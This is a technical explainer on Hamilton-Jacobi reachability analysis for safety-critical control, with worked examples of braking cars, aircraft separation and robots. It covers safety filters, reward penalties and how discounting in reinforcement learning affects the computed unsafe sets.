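# Hamilton-Jacobi reachability as a safety analysis for failures that are hard to specify

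## What is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and which failures are hard to specify?

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes. Given a model of how a system moves and a set of failures the system must avoid, the method computes every state from which the system can no longer avoid failure. For every other state, it computes the action that best avoids failure. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) lists avoidance as one of the method's five standard tasks. The other four require the system to reach a target, with or without dangers on the way.

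The *state* of a system is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment, complete enough that knowing its past would not improve a prediction. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. An *action* is what the controller chooses at that moment, such as how hard to brake. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, written s′ = f(s, a). A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it can be a formula, a neural network or a human driver's habits.

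*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error. The designer writes a reward, which is a number for each step, and training adjusts the policy to make the sum of the rewards as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less. The policies whose safety is in doubt are often trained this way. Reinforcement learning algorithms can also approximate the reachability computation itself when the system is too large for exact methods. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys this use.

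### Having failed and being bound to fail

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability relies on the difference between a failure that has already happened and one that can no longer be prevented. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates this with a robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. If the arm yanks the bottom of the bag upwards too fast, there is a moment when no sweet has reached the table but a spill is certain, even if the arm slows down or tilts the bag another way.

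The *failure set* contains the states that count as failure, here those with sweets already on the table. The *unsafe set* contains the failure set and every state from which the system will reach it whatever the controller does. An alarm that goes off only in the failure set is too late to prevent the failure.

As another example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall, on a road too narrow for swerving, and can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop. The driver can still stop in time from 50 metres away, but at 30 metres can no longer avoid a crash. At half the speed, the car needs only 10 metres to stop, so 30 metres is a safe distance. Distance alone therefore does not separate safe states from unsafe ones. Derajić (2026) makes this point about robots in general in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for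 Real-Time Robot Navigation*, noting that speed, orientation and the motion of the obstacle all matter.

Influences that the controller does not choose, such as wind or another driver, also affect real systems. Control theorists call these *disturbances*, and reachability analysis treats them as an opponent who does the worst that stated bounds allow. Suppose rain may reduce the car's braking to any value between 4 and 5. At 4, the car needs 50 metres to stop. From 45 metres it may or may not stop in time, and the method places that state in the unsafe set because no action guarantees a stop. Strictly, then, "unsafe" means that the controller cannot guarantee avoiding failure under the worst disturbance. It means certain failure only when there is no disturbance.

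The standard set-up gives the opponent a small advantage, because the disturbance may depend on the action the controller is taking at that instant, though not on future actions. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain why this is reasonable even for wind, which does not react to the controller. A guarantee has to cover every wind that could blow, including the one that happens to be worst for the action taken.

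All of this depends on the model. Derajić calls a collision unavoidable "under the assumed models". The analysis will wrongly classify some states as unsafe if the modeller forgets that the car can swerve, and some as safe if the modeller forgets the rain.

### From pursuit games to air traffic

The idea of the opponent comes from Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician who worked from 1948 to 1954 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute then backed by the Air Force. According to MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, an online biography, his colleagues were looking for the best way for a missile to chase an aircraft, but each scheme they proposed failed against some evasive manoeuvre. Isaacs concluded that they could not answer the question without also asking for the best way to evade. His first report, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), includes a driver who tries to run down a pedestrian in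 a large empty parking lot. He called such contests *differential games* because differential equations describe how the players move, and his theory became public only with a book in 1965. Bernhard (2015) explains in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* that the main issue in these games is to separate the starting states from which the pursuer can force a capture from those in which the evader can always escape. Finding the unsafe set is the same problem, with failure in place of capture. The method is called "Hamilton-Jacobi" because the equation Isaacs derived for the outcome under best play belongs to a family that William Rowan Hamilton and Carl Jacobi developed for mechanics in the nineteenth century. "Reachability" refers to the question of which states can reach a given set.

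Isaacs distinguished games of kind, which end in a yes or a no, from games of degree, which end in a number. Reachability is a game of kind, and yes-or-no answers are awkward to compute over a continuous space. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, turned it into a game of degree. For two aircraft, the number is how close they come under best play on both sides, minus the smallest permitted distance. This number is a continuous function of the state, and the boundary of the unsafe set is the contour where it equals zero. Such a contour is called a level set, and good numerical methods for computing level sets already existed. A game that scores only the final moment would let the controller "avoid" an obstacle by driving into it and out the other side before time ran out. Mitchell and colleagues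 prevented this in their proof by allowing the opponent to freeze the motion at any time, so that a system that has once entered the failure set is scored as if it stayed there. They called the result the backward reachable set. Later authors, including Bansal and colleagues, use that name for the states that can reach failure at exactly the final moment, and call the set that matters for safety the backward reachable *tube*.

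Their main example was air traffic. Controllers must keep aircraft at cruising height more than five nautical miles apart, so the failure set consists of all states in which two aircraft are closer than that. The model is deliberately simple. Each aircraft flies at a fixed speed in a horizontal plane and can only turn. Only relative position and relative heading matter, so three numbers describe the state. The analysis treats one aircraft as the evader and the other as the pursuer, then swaps their roles. The resulting unsafe set extends many miles ahead of an aircraft and hardly at all behind it. This is expected, since aircraft cannot fly backwards, but few people could draw the set's exact shape.

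Isaacs's theory gives an exact solution for two identical vehicles, and Mitchell and colleagues compared their program's results with it at about 240,000 points. The average error was below 3% of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell. They then tested precomputed unsafe sets on about 1,600 examples from the Oakland control centre, which handles northern California and Nevada. The method caught all potential conflicts and raised three false alarms.

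That is a good result, but the paper only summarises the trial and gives no count of the real conflicts among the 1,600 cases, so it is hard to say how severe the test was. In one recorded conflict, a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles entered the unsafe set of a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco. No loss of separation followed, because a controller told the second aircraft to descend to 24,000 feet. The model does not include altitude, and the Anchorage flight was not trying to cause a collision. The alarm was still right, because in the model's plane, turning alone could not guarantee separation against the worst that the other aircraft might do.

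### Three ways in which a failure is hard to specify

People mean quite different things when they call a failure "hard to specify", and a remedy for one may not help with another.

In the aircraft example, the failure is easy to write as a single inequality, "closer than five miles". It is harder to specify which positions outside that range are already too dangerous, because that depends on heading, speed and turning ability together. An engineer who writes the warning rule by hand will probably use something like a larger circle, say ten miles, which is too cautious behind the aircraft and may be too small in front. With the classical method, the engineer specifies only the failure set, and the computation finds the other dangerous positions.

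Spilled sweets are harder to specify. Anybody can see that a bag has spilled, but the classical method needs the failure as a condition on coordinates, typically a distance to some forbidden region, and it is not clear which coordinates to use. One could in principle list the position of every sweet and the shape of the bag, but a robot with a camera does not observe these directly, only pixels. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, the size that Nakamura and colleagues use in a simulated driving task, holds 49,152 numbers, and nobody can write the inequality on those numbers that means "spilled". Their other examples, such as coffee that overflows because the robot pours too fast, are hard to specify for the same reason.

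In other cases, the physics is the obstacle. Suppose a robot pulls a mug from a crowded cupboard and the other dishes fall out. The failure is fairly easy to define from the positions of the dishes, since a dish has failed if it is on the floor. But nobody can easily write down the function f that describes how pulling one mug moves all the other dishes through contact and friction. Without f, we can't reason backwards from the failure set, however precisely it is defined. A good simulator can sometimes replace the equations, but Nakamura and colleagues judge both hand-written models and high-fidelity simulators currently inadequate for things like the behaviour of liquids. Ganai and colleagues add the more ordinary case in which the engineer has incomplete knowledge of the system.

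The classical method takes the failure set and the dynamics as given, so it can help only with the run-up. The other two difficulties call for models learned from data. A network trained on images that people have labelled "failed" or "not failed" can replace the missing inequality, and one trained on recordings of a robot's actions and their consequences can replace the missing physics. The bag of sweets needs both networks. With them, the same backward reasoning can be used to find the moment after which the spill is certain. Any guarantee then holds only as far as the learned models are right. The first network also cannot be trained to detect failures that people cannot recognise from the outcome, because nobody can label them.

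### Signs, and the case of exactly zero

The analysis uses two functions. The *margin function* ℓ gives each state a number that is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. The *safety value function* V gives the smallest margin the system will have from that state onward if it avoids failure as well as it can. For the car in dry weather, ℓ is the distance to the wall. At 50 metres and 20 metres per second, ℓ is 50 and V is 10. At 30 metres and the same speed, ℓ is still positive but V is negative. The unsafe set is the set of states with V < 0.

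Papers use different sign conventions. From here on, a negative value means failure and the controller tries to maximise the value, as in Nakamura and colleagues. Ganai and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which the safety function is positive in failure and the controller tries to minimise it. Formulas from papers that use this convention appear below with their signs flipped.

The theorem of 2005 counts states with a value of exactly zero as unsafe, but Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, found that it lacks a condition. In their counterexample, a point drifts towards an obstacle that is itself a single point. The controller may push sideways with any strength up to a limit, while the disturbance must always push at full strength, to the left or to the right. By switching sides quickly, the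 disturbance can make the eventual miss as small as it likes, so the value is zero. But because it can never push with strength zero, it eventually moves the point slightly off course, and from then on the controller can push the same way to preserve the gap and avoid the obstacle. The theorem holds again if the possible effects of the disturbance form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also possible. Hirsch and colleagues do not think practitioners need to worry about this. That seems reasonable for the numerical methods of 2005, whose errors can fall on either side of the true value, so a computed zero could not show whether a state is safe.

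## How does the method mark out failure without a hand-written reward?

Computing the safety value function V directly from its definition is infeasible. To find V(s), the value of a state s, we would have to try every possible sequence of actions from s, follow each one forever, note its worst moment, and keep the sequence whose worst moment is least bad. Reachability analysis replaces this search with an equation that relates the value of each state to the values of the states one step away. The equation uses only the margin function ℓ and the dynamics f, so it needs no reward.

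### An equation for the worst moment

Take any sequence of actions that starts in s. Its worst margin is either the margin now, ℓ(s), or the worst margin it meets later, whichever is smaller. The controller can no longer change ℓ(s). It can choose the action a, which leads to the state f(s, a), and the best it can achieve from there is by definition V(f(s, a)). Therefore

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

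Nakamura and colleagues call this the safety Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, who showed in the 1950s how to break long decision problems into single steps.

We can check the equation by hand using the braking car. At distance d from the wall and speed v, the car's margin is ℓ = d. Full braking at 5 metres per second squared stops it after v²/10 metres, so V = d − v²/10. The table shows two cars braking fully from 20 metres per second, one starting 50 metres from the wall and the other 30.

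| Seconds | Speed (m/s) | ℓ, start at 50 m | V, start at 50 m | ℓ, start at 30 m | V, start at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 30 | −10 |
| 1 | 15 | 32.5 | 10 | 12.5 | −10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 3 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 | −7.5 | −10 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |

A real car that started at 30 metres would hit the wall after two seconds, at 10 metres per second. The calculation ignores the collision, so −10 means that the car would have stopped 10 metres behind the wall.

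Suppose the driver at 50 metres picks a braking strength once a second. Full braking leads to a state where V is 10. Braking at 3 leads to 31.5 metres at a speed of 17, where V is 2.6. Coasting leads to 30 metres at a speed of 20, where V is −10. The highest of these values is 10 and the current margin is 50. The smaller of the two is 10, so the equation holds.

In this example ℓ(s) doesn't decide the minimum until the car has stopped, but without it in the equation, a car that had crashed through a fence and was driving away on the far side would count as safe. The minimum also keeps V from exceeding ℓ, so Derajić writes V as the margin minus a correction for the robot's dynamics. For the car, the correction is the stopping distance v²/10.

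Most systems have no such formula. For these, one can start with V = ℓ and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation. After k rounds, this gives the best achievable worst margin over the next k steps. For the car at 30 metres, the successive values are 30, 12.5, 0, −7.5 and −10, and they then stay at −10. An analysis that looked only one second ahead would have classified this car as safe. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in their tutorial on such methods, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, that for many systems of interest the values settle in this way as the horizon grows.

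The starting point matters because the equation also has wrong solutions. If ℓ is nowhere below −50, then V = −50 in every state satisfies the equation, but it marks even a parked car as unable to avoid failure. Starting from ℓ avoids such solutions, but a learning algorithm that starts from arbitrary values may not.

For a system that moves continuously, the equation becomes

min{ ℓ − V, max over u of ∇V·f } = 0,

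where u is the control at that instant, f now gives the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V lists the slopes of V, one for each coordinate of the state. The product ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. For the car, V rises by 1 for each extra metre of distance and falls by v/5 for each extra metre per second of speed. With braking strength b, V therefore changes at the rate −v + vb/5. At b = 5 the rate is zero, and at any weaker braking it is negative. Coasting at 20 metres per second costs 20 metres of V every second. Meanwhile ℓ − V equals v²/10, which is positive, so the smaller of the two terms is zero. In general, either the worst moment is the present one, or the best available action exactly preserves V.

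V can have kinks where its slopes don't exist, for example where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. Mathematicians therefore use a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution, which allows kinks. Wang and colleagues add that the value over an unlimited horizon can even jump from one state to its neighbour.

### An opponent on the brakes

If rain may weaken the brakes to as little as 4 metres per second squared, the equation needs one more operation. With w for the disturbance, here the grip of the road, it becomes

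V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) }.

The controller picks the action with the best result, assuming an opponent then picks the worst w for that action. Here the opponent always picks w = 4, so the stopping distance becomes v²/8 and V = d − v²/8. The value is now 10 at 60 metres, 0 at 50 metres and −5 at 45 metres. On a dry road, the car at 50 metres had a value of 10.

Full braking keeps V constant when grip is at its worst. If the road allows a deceleration of 5 m/s², V initially rises at 5 metres per second, and a car that started at V = 0 stops 10 metres short of the wall. The guarantee requires the driver to brake earlier than is necessary on most roads.

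The order of the two operations reflects the opponent's small advantage of seeing the current action. The order makes no difference for brakes, because weak grip is worst at any pedal position. It can matter for a drone in a narrow corridor, where the worst gust comes from the side the drone is leaning away from. According to Hirsch and colleagues, a positive V means that for every strategy the opponent might follow, some sequence of controls avoids failure, while a negative V means that the opponent has a single strategy that defeats every sequence of controls.

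### From a number to an action

In each state, the safety policy takes the action that leads to the highest V. In continuous time, it takes the control that maximises ∇V·f under the worst disturbance. For the car, this means full braking at both 40 and 400 metres, since anything weaker lowers V. A car that followed only this policy would stop at once and never reach its destination.

Engineers therefore use a safety filter to combine it with a task policy, which does the driving. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes such filters as a way to ensure safety for any task policy: the filter checks whether each proposed action would lead to a later violation and modifies it if necessary. The simplest filter lets the task policy act while V is positive and switches to the safety policy when V reaches zero. On a dry road, the car can keep going at 20 metres per second until it is 40 metres from the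 wall. The filter then brakes fully, and the car stops just short of the wall.

This works if the filter checks V continuously, or at least very often. A controller that acts once a second can switch too late. At 50 metres V is 10, so the filter lets the task policy coast, and a second later the car is at 30 metres and V is −10. Wang and colleagues give a discrete-time version that checks the next state instead. The filter accepts a proposed action a if V(f(s, a)) is at least zero, and otherwise takes the safety policy's action. At 50 metres, it would reject coasting but accept braking at 3 m/s², which leaves V at 2.6.

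To prove that this filter works, suppose V(s) is at least zero. If the filter accepts the task policy's action, the next state's value is also at least zero, because the filter checks for this. If it rejects the action, the safety policy chooses the action with the highest next value, which by the equation for V is at least V(s), and so at least zero. The value therefore never becomes negative. Since ℓ is never smaller than V, the margin never becomes negative either, and the system never enters the failure set. With disturbances, the same argument holds if the filter tests the worst next state.

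The proof doesn't depend on how good the task policy is, so the policy could be a badly trained network or a person trying to crash the car. The filter is also as permissive as any filter with this guarantee can be, since every action it rejects could lead to a state from which no policy could guarantee avoiding failure.

Switching at the boundary makes for an uncomfortable drive, however, because the car doesn't brake until the last moment and then brakes fully. If the task policy keeps steering back towards the boundary, control can switch rapidly between the two policies, which engineers call chatter. Wang and colleagues compare the switch with filters based on *control barrier functions*. These functions also mark a safe set by their sign, but the filter limits how fast the function's value may fall, and the limit tightens to zero at the boundary. Among the actions within the limit, the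 filter picks the one closest to what the task policy proposed.

V itself can serve as the barrier function for the car. Suppose the rate at which V falls, per second, may not exceed V's current value. Then −v + vb/5 must be at least −V, so b must be at least 5(1 − V/v). A car travelling at 20 metres per second has to start braking at 60 metres. If it were still travelling at that speed at 50 metres, it would have to brake at half strength, and at 40 metres it would have to brake at full strength. The ride is smoother, but the filter now overrules some actions that were still safe. For systems without a known V, someone has to find another valid barrier function. There is no general method for finding one, and the functions people find often certify a smaller safe set than V does.

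### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that V and f are exactly right, so the model must have the true dynamics and action limits, and the disturbance must stay within its bounds. In continuous time, the theory also needs technical conditions, most importantly that small changes in state cause only proportionally small changes in f. This ensures that a given start and sequence of inputs lead to exactly one future. The system must also start outside the unsafe set, because no filter can help a system that starts inside it, such as the car that starts at 30 metres.

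In discrete time, the proof covers only the moments when the controller acts. A small robot that travels 20 metres per second and checks its state every 0.05 seconds moves one metre between checks, so it could pass through a post half a metre thick without being inside it at any check. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that safety between steps needs separate attention in practice.

The filter also needs the true state. Suppose the car's speedometer reads 19 when the speed is 20. The filter computes a stopping distance of 36.1 metres and does not intervene until the wall is that close, when the true value is already −3.9. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) say it is unsound to run the ordinary filter on an estimate, because the true state may already be in the unsafe set when the filter engages, and because the error keeps changing as new measurements arrive, so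 a safety margin that is large enough now may be too small later. They include the estimate and its uncertainty in the state and let the opponent choose the surprises in the measurements, within bounds. In their simulations, this nearly eliminated the collisions that the ordinary filter had caused. The guarantee is weaker, though, because it only keeps the true state outside the failure set with a chosen probability, such as 99%, at each instant. An hour has many instants, so this does not imply a 99% chance of an accident-free hour, and Paudel and Borquez do not claim that it does.

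### Why a sum can buy a failure

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route that earns a reward of 20 but ends in a collision, or a safe route that earns 8. The designer has set a penalty of 10 for collisions, so the fast route totals 10 and the safe route 8. If reinforcement learning works well, it will produce a robot that collides, because the penalty is smaller than the 12-point difference in reward between the routes.

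A reward for speed cannot offset a failure in the safety value V. The fast route has a negative margin at some point, and no other point can make up for it because V depends on the minimum margin, not the total. Raising the reward for speed from 20 to 2,000 does not change V because the reward is not in its equation.

A collision penalty is harder to set when collisions happen by chance, because reinforcement learning ordinarily maximises the expected total reward, as Ganai and colleagues explain. If the fast route leads to a collision on one trip in ten, its expected total is 20 minus a tenth of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 120 before the safe route has the higher expected total. To work out that threshold, the designer has to know how often collisions happen. Reachability analysis does not require this frequency. If the event that causes the collision lies within the disturbance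 bounds and no action guarantees an escape, the analysis rules out that route, however rare the event.

Comparing V with a reward slightly favors V, because the reward here must cover both delivering the parcel and preventing collisions, while V covers only collisions. A robot that never leaves the depot has an excellent V but delivers nothing. The task policy therefore still needs a reward, a set of demonstrations or a human driver, and the filter only removes the need to set a penalty for failure.

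### Would a large enough penalty do the same?

In the example without chance, a penalty of 10 is too small, but any penalty above 12 makes the robot take the safe route. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that a large enough penalty works far more generally. Under the paper's conditions, there is a finite threshold above which any penalty makes every optimal policy avoid failure from every state where failure can be avoided. These policies also earn the most reward among all policies that avoid failure in this way. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory. The designer gets safety and task performance from one function, which ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can approximate, and does not need to switch between policies.

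The proof compares the reward a policy can collect before failure with the penalty for failing. Suppose that failure follows within T steps from any state in the unsafe set. The policy can collect only a limited reward in that time. A discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards and penalties at each step, so a penalty of size p still counts for at least γᵀp. If p is large enough, the discounted penalty outweighs any reward the policy could have collected.

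The threshold contains the factor 1/γᵀ, so it grows exponentially with the time to failure, T. With γ = 0.9, a penalty applied 60 steps later is discounted to less than 1/500 of its size. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. Its deliberately perverse reward is −1 per unit of time on the shelf and +1 per unit while falling. With the paper's other settings, their formula gives a required penalty of about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 295 if it lasts five.

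In another example, a simplified satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the reward is only for being at rest at the target height, any positive penalty for failure suffices. A more common reward gives 1 for being near that height at any speed. This also rewards some states from which failure is unavoidable, so the penalty must reach 111. With a reward that penalizes high speed and thrust, the penalty for failure must reach 136. Nobody could have guessed these numbers from the rewards, whose size is around 1. The general formula for the threshold needs the longest time to failure and the lowest value of any safe state, which Massiani and colleagues concede are often difficult to obtain.

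One can also recover the unsafe set from a penalised value function by finding the level that separates safe states from those where failure is unavoidable. When the satellite's reward penalised speed and thrust, that level lay between −4.54 and −4.53, so even a small error in a learned approximation would misplace the boundary. With no task reward, any positive penalty works and zero is a correct level. A discounted sum can therefore mark out the same safe set as V if it contains only the failure penalty. This suggests that the delivery robot's problem comes less from summing over time than from including the task and the failure in the same sum.

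The theorem also requires deterministic dynamics, although Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to worst-case disturbances. Training must find the exact optimum, and they say their analysis no longer holds once a neural network represents the value function. A network that approximates V raises a similar problem. The theorem also needs a bound on the time to failure, which many smooth models used in control do not provide.

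Finally, the designer must tolerate no risk. Suppose a small risk is acceptable and a risky action earns a high reward. If the penalty is below a critical value, the best policy always takes the action, and if it is above that value, the best policy never does. At exactly the critical value, taking the action at any frequency is equally good, so the penalty cannot keep the policy to the permitted frequency.

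Penalties can still work. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalties produced controllers that satisfied the safety constraints and outperformed an algorithm designed for constrained problems. But how large the penalty must be depends on the reward, so a designer who changes the task has to check the penalty again. The same V works for every task policy, as long as the failure set and the model stay the same.

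### What people still have to supply

Reachability analysis also starts from a hand-written number, the margin ℓ, but the unsafe set depends only on the sign of ℓ, so nobody has to decide how large a penalty failure should carry. Apart from borderline cases where the value is exactly zero, V is negative when every available course of action leads at some time to a negative margin. Any two margin functions that are negative in the same states therefore give the same unsafe set. If ℓ is d³ instead of d, the values for the car on a dry road change from 10 and −10 to 1,000 and −1,000. If ℓ is +1 in front of the wall and −1 behind it, the values are +1 and −1.

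The size of ℓ does affect the safety policy. With margins of ±1, every action of the car at 30 metres has the value −1, so the policy has no basis for choosing to brake, and the continuous equation has no slope to use. The usual choice for ℓ is the signed distance to the failure set, which Bansal and colleagues note is always available in principle. The size of ℓ also affects the unsafe set itself once the computation discounts later steps.

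People must decide which states count as failure, how the system moves, what the actions can do, and how bad the disturbances may be. The last decision is a judgement about how cautious to be. If the modeller assumes that rain may reduce braking to 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 200 metres to stop. If black ice may reduce it to zero, no distance is enough, and every car moving towards the wall counts as unsafe. Ganai and colleagues list excessive caution among the method's open problems and point to work that treats disturbances as random.

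Leaving a failure out of the failure set is more dangerous, because the method does not protect against unlisted failures. Suppose a car has a wall 42 metres ahead and a lorry 5 metres behind, with both vehicles travelling at 20 metres per second. The lorry starts to brake at once, but only at 4 metres per second squared. If the failure set contains only the wall, V is 2, and the safety policy brakes fully, causing the lorry to hit the car.

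To include the lorry, the modeller takes the smaller of the two margins as the new ℓ and computes V again. The lorry needs 50 metres to stop, so it would come to rest 45 metres ahead of the car's current position, beyond the wall. The car must hit the wall or be hit from behind, although it could have avoided either danger alone. Computing an unsafe set for each danger and taking their union would miss this state.

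## What does discounting do to the answer?

Repeatedly applying the equation for V gives the right values if the first guess is the margin function ℓ and the computer can update every state. In reinforcement learning, a neural network usually starts with arbitrary values and learns only from the states the system visits. Researchers therefore add a discount factor γ to the equation, which makes learning converge but can change which states count as unsafe.

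### Why learning needs a contraction

When the system moves from state s to state s′, the learning algorithm computes the right-hand side of the equation using its current estimate for s′. It then moves its estimate for s a little towards the result. This procedure, *temporal-difference learning*, computes estimates from other estimates, so it works only if early errors shrink towards zero.

The plain safety equation corrects estimates that are too high, but it can preserve estimates that are too low. Suppose a broken-down car stands 10 metres from the wall and cannot move, so its true value is 10. If the network's first estimate is −3, the equation gives min{10, −3} = −3 at every update, and the car is permanently classed as doomed. An estimate of 50 would drop to 10 at the first full update.

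An update is a *contraction* if it multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most a fixed factor below 1, where distance means the largest difference in any state. A contraction has exactly one solution, and repeated updates lead to it from any starting point. The update for the usual discounted sum of rewards is a contraction, but *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) shows that the update for the plain safety equation is not. Any constant below the lowest margin solves that equation, so repeated updates never bring two such constants closer together.

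### The discounted safety equation

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced the version that later work mostly builds on:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends now and the score is the current margin; otherwise, the undiscounted equation applies. For the broken-down car at γ = 0.9, the estimate of −3 rises to −1.7, −0.53 and 0.52 over successive full updates, then continues towards 10.

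To show that this update is a contraction, let V and W be two guesses that differ by at most D in any state. For every action, the next values under V and W differ by at most D, so the best next values also differ by at most D. Taking the minimum with the same number ℓ(s) cannot widen that gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γD. The term (1 − γ) ℓ(s) is the same for both guesses, so it cancels when we subtract. The argument also holds with an opponent who minimises over disturbances, because that minimum cannot widen the gap either.

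This property lets ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms approximate V from experience, without a formula for the dynamics. Ganai and colleagues report in their survey that the largest system in the 2018 paper by Akametalu and colleagues has 3 state dimensions, and the largest in the 2019 paper has 18.

### A doomed chain that scores as safe

Consider a system with only one possible trajectory, along which its margins are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and then −1 forever. Every state on this trajectory leads to failure, so the undiscounted safety value is −1 throughout. The discounted equation, computed backwards from the failure, gives the following values.

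| Margin ℓ | Plain V | Discounted V, γ = 0.9 | Discounted V, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | +0.249 | −0.862 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.168 | −0.911 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.520 | −0.950 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.800 | −0.980 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At γ = 0.9, the state with margin 4 is wrongly classified as safe. The margins on this chain never rise, so the discounted value is a weighted average of them. The failure is four steps away and gets a weight of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The four positive margins share the remaining 0.34, but they are large enough to make the average positive.

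The exact solution of the discounted equation can err only by classifying a doomed state as safe, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a safety method. Applying the discounted update to the undiscounted value V gives (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γV(s), because the minimum inside the equation equals V(s). This result is at least V(s), since ℓ is never smaller than V. Further updates cannot bring the value below V(s), because higher next values never lead to a lower result. The discounted value therefore lies between V and ℓ, so it never classifies a recoverable state as doomed.

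Discounting also breaks the proof that a safety filter works. The proof requires every state with a value of at least zero to have an action that leads to another such state. The state with margin 4 has a value of +0.249, but its only successor has a value of −0.168. A filter that uses the discounted value therefore classifies the first state as safe but has no acceptable action there.

With discounting, the size of ℓ matters as well as its sign. If the margins before the failure are 40, 30, 20 and 10 instead, the first state gets a value of +0.029 even at γ = 0.99. If they are all 1, it gets −0.312 at γ = 0.9 and correctly counts as unsafe. All three chains have the same failure set and dynamics. An engineer who measures distance in centimetres but leaves the margin inside the failure set at −1 can therefore make an unsafe state count as safe. Multiplying all margins by the same positive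 number is harmless, because it scales every value by that number and leaves the signs unchanged.

The discount factor also determines how far ahead the method detects danger. If the margin is +1 before the failure and −1 from then on, a state n steps before the failure has the value 1 − 2γⁿ. This value is negative up to 6 steps before the failure at γ = 0.9, 68 steps at 0.99 and 692 steps at 0.999. A robot that acts 20 times a second would get 0.3, 3.4 or about 35 seconds of warning.

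A γ very close to 1 would solve this, but it weakens the contraction. Reducing an initial error to a hundredth takes up to 44 full rounds of updates at γ = 0.9, about 460 at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999. Training therefore usually starts with a low γ and raises it towards 1. The discounted value approaches the plain V as γ approaches 1, but a training run stops at some γ below 1.

### Discounting the margin itself

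The false safe arises because the equation averages positive margins with negative ones. One can avoid the average by multiplying each margin by γ once for every step of delay and taking the smallest result:

V(s) = max over policies of min over t of γᵗ ℓ(s_t),

where s_t is the state after t steps. The matching one-step equation is V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ max over a of V(f(s, a)) }. Since γᵗ is positive, discounting never changes the sign of a margin. On the original chain at γ = 0.9, the discounted margins are 4, 2.7, 1.62, 0.729 and −0.656, and later ones are closer to zero. The first state gets −0.656, so the method correctly judges it unsafe.

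El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) supply the continuous-time theory for this version in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*. They prove that the update is a contraction and that its only solution also solves the corresponding Hamilton-Jacobi equation. A learning algorithm that finds this solution has therefore found the right reachable set. Their proofs cover reaching a set without an opponent, and they say the case of avoidance is entirely analogous. In their numerical experiments, the learned solutions agreed closely with conventional ones, and the zero contours lined up.

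Over an infinite horizon, discounting gives a value of zero to every state from which the system can stay out of the failure set. If a car is parked 10 metres from the wall, its discounted margins are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, which approach zero, so its value is zero. A car parked 1 metre from the wall has the same value. Only states from which failure is unavoidable have values below zero. The set V < 0 is therefore still the unsafe set, but the set V ≤ 0 contains every state.

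A filter that intervenes when V is close to zero would thus intervene everywhere. The safety policy also has no reason to prefer 10 metres of clearance to 1, because every action that keeps the car safe has the same value. When V is learned, small errors around zero also determine which states count as safe. If the failure has a margin of −1 and lies 100 steps ahead, the exact value at γ = 0.9 is about −0.00003, which is too small for any neural network to distinguish reliably from zero. So γ still limits how far ahead a learned V can detect danger, although the exact V has no such limit.

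A finite horizon helps a little, but the value then describes safety only until the horizon ends. Over 20 steps at γ = 0.9, the car 10 metres from the wall still has a value of 1.2, and the car at 1 metre has 0.12. El-Hajj and colleagues also treat this case, with the remaining time as an extra input.

### Shifting the margin first

Akametalu and colleagues had considered discounting ℓ directly in 2018 and rejected it. Discounting should make a distant event matter less, they argue, but a positive margin that shrinks with delay becomes more likely to be the minimum. Their remedy is to subtract a constant L, at least as large as any margin, so that all the numbers are zero or negative. They then discount, take the worst moment and add L back:

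Z(s) = L + max over policies of min over t of γᵗ (ℓ(s_t) − L).

A distant moment now counts for less whether its margin is good or bad. The update is a contraction, and a state whose margin stays at 2 has a value of 2. But a value of zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe states. With L = 4 and γ = 0.9, the first state of the chain has a value of +0.720, which wrongly marks it as safe, an even worse error than under the 2019 equation.

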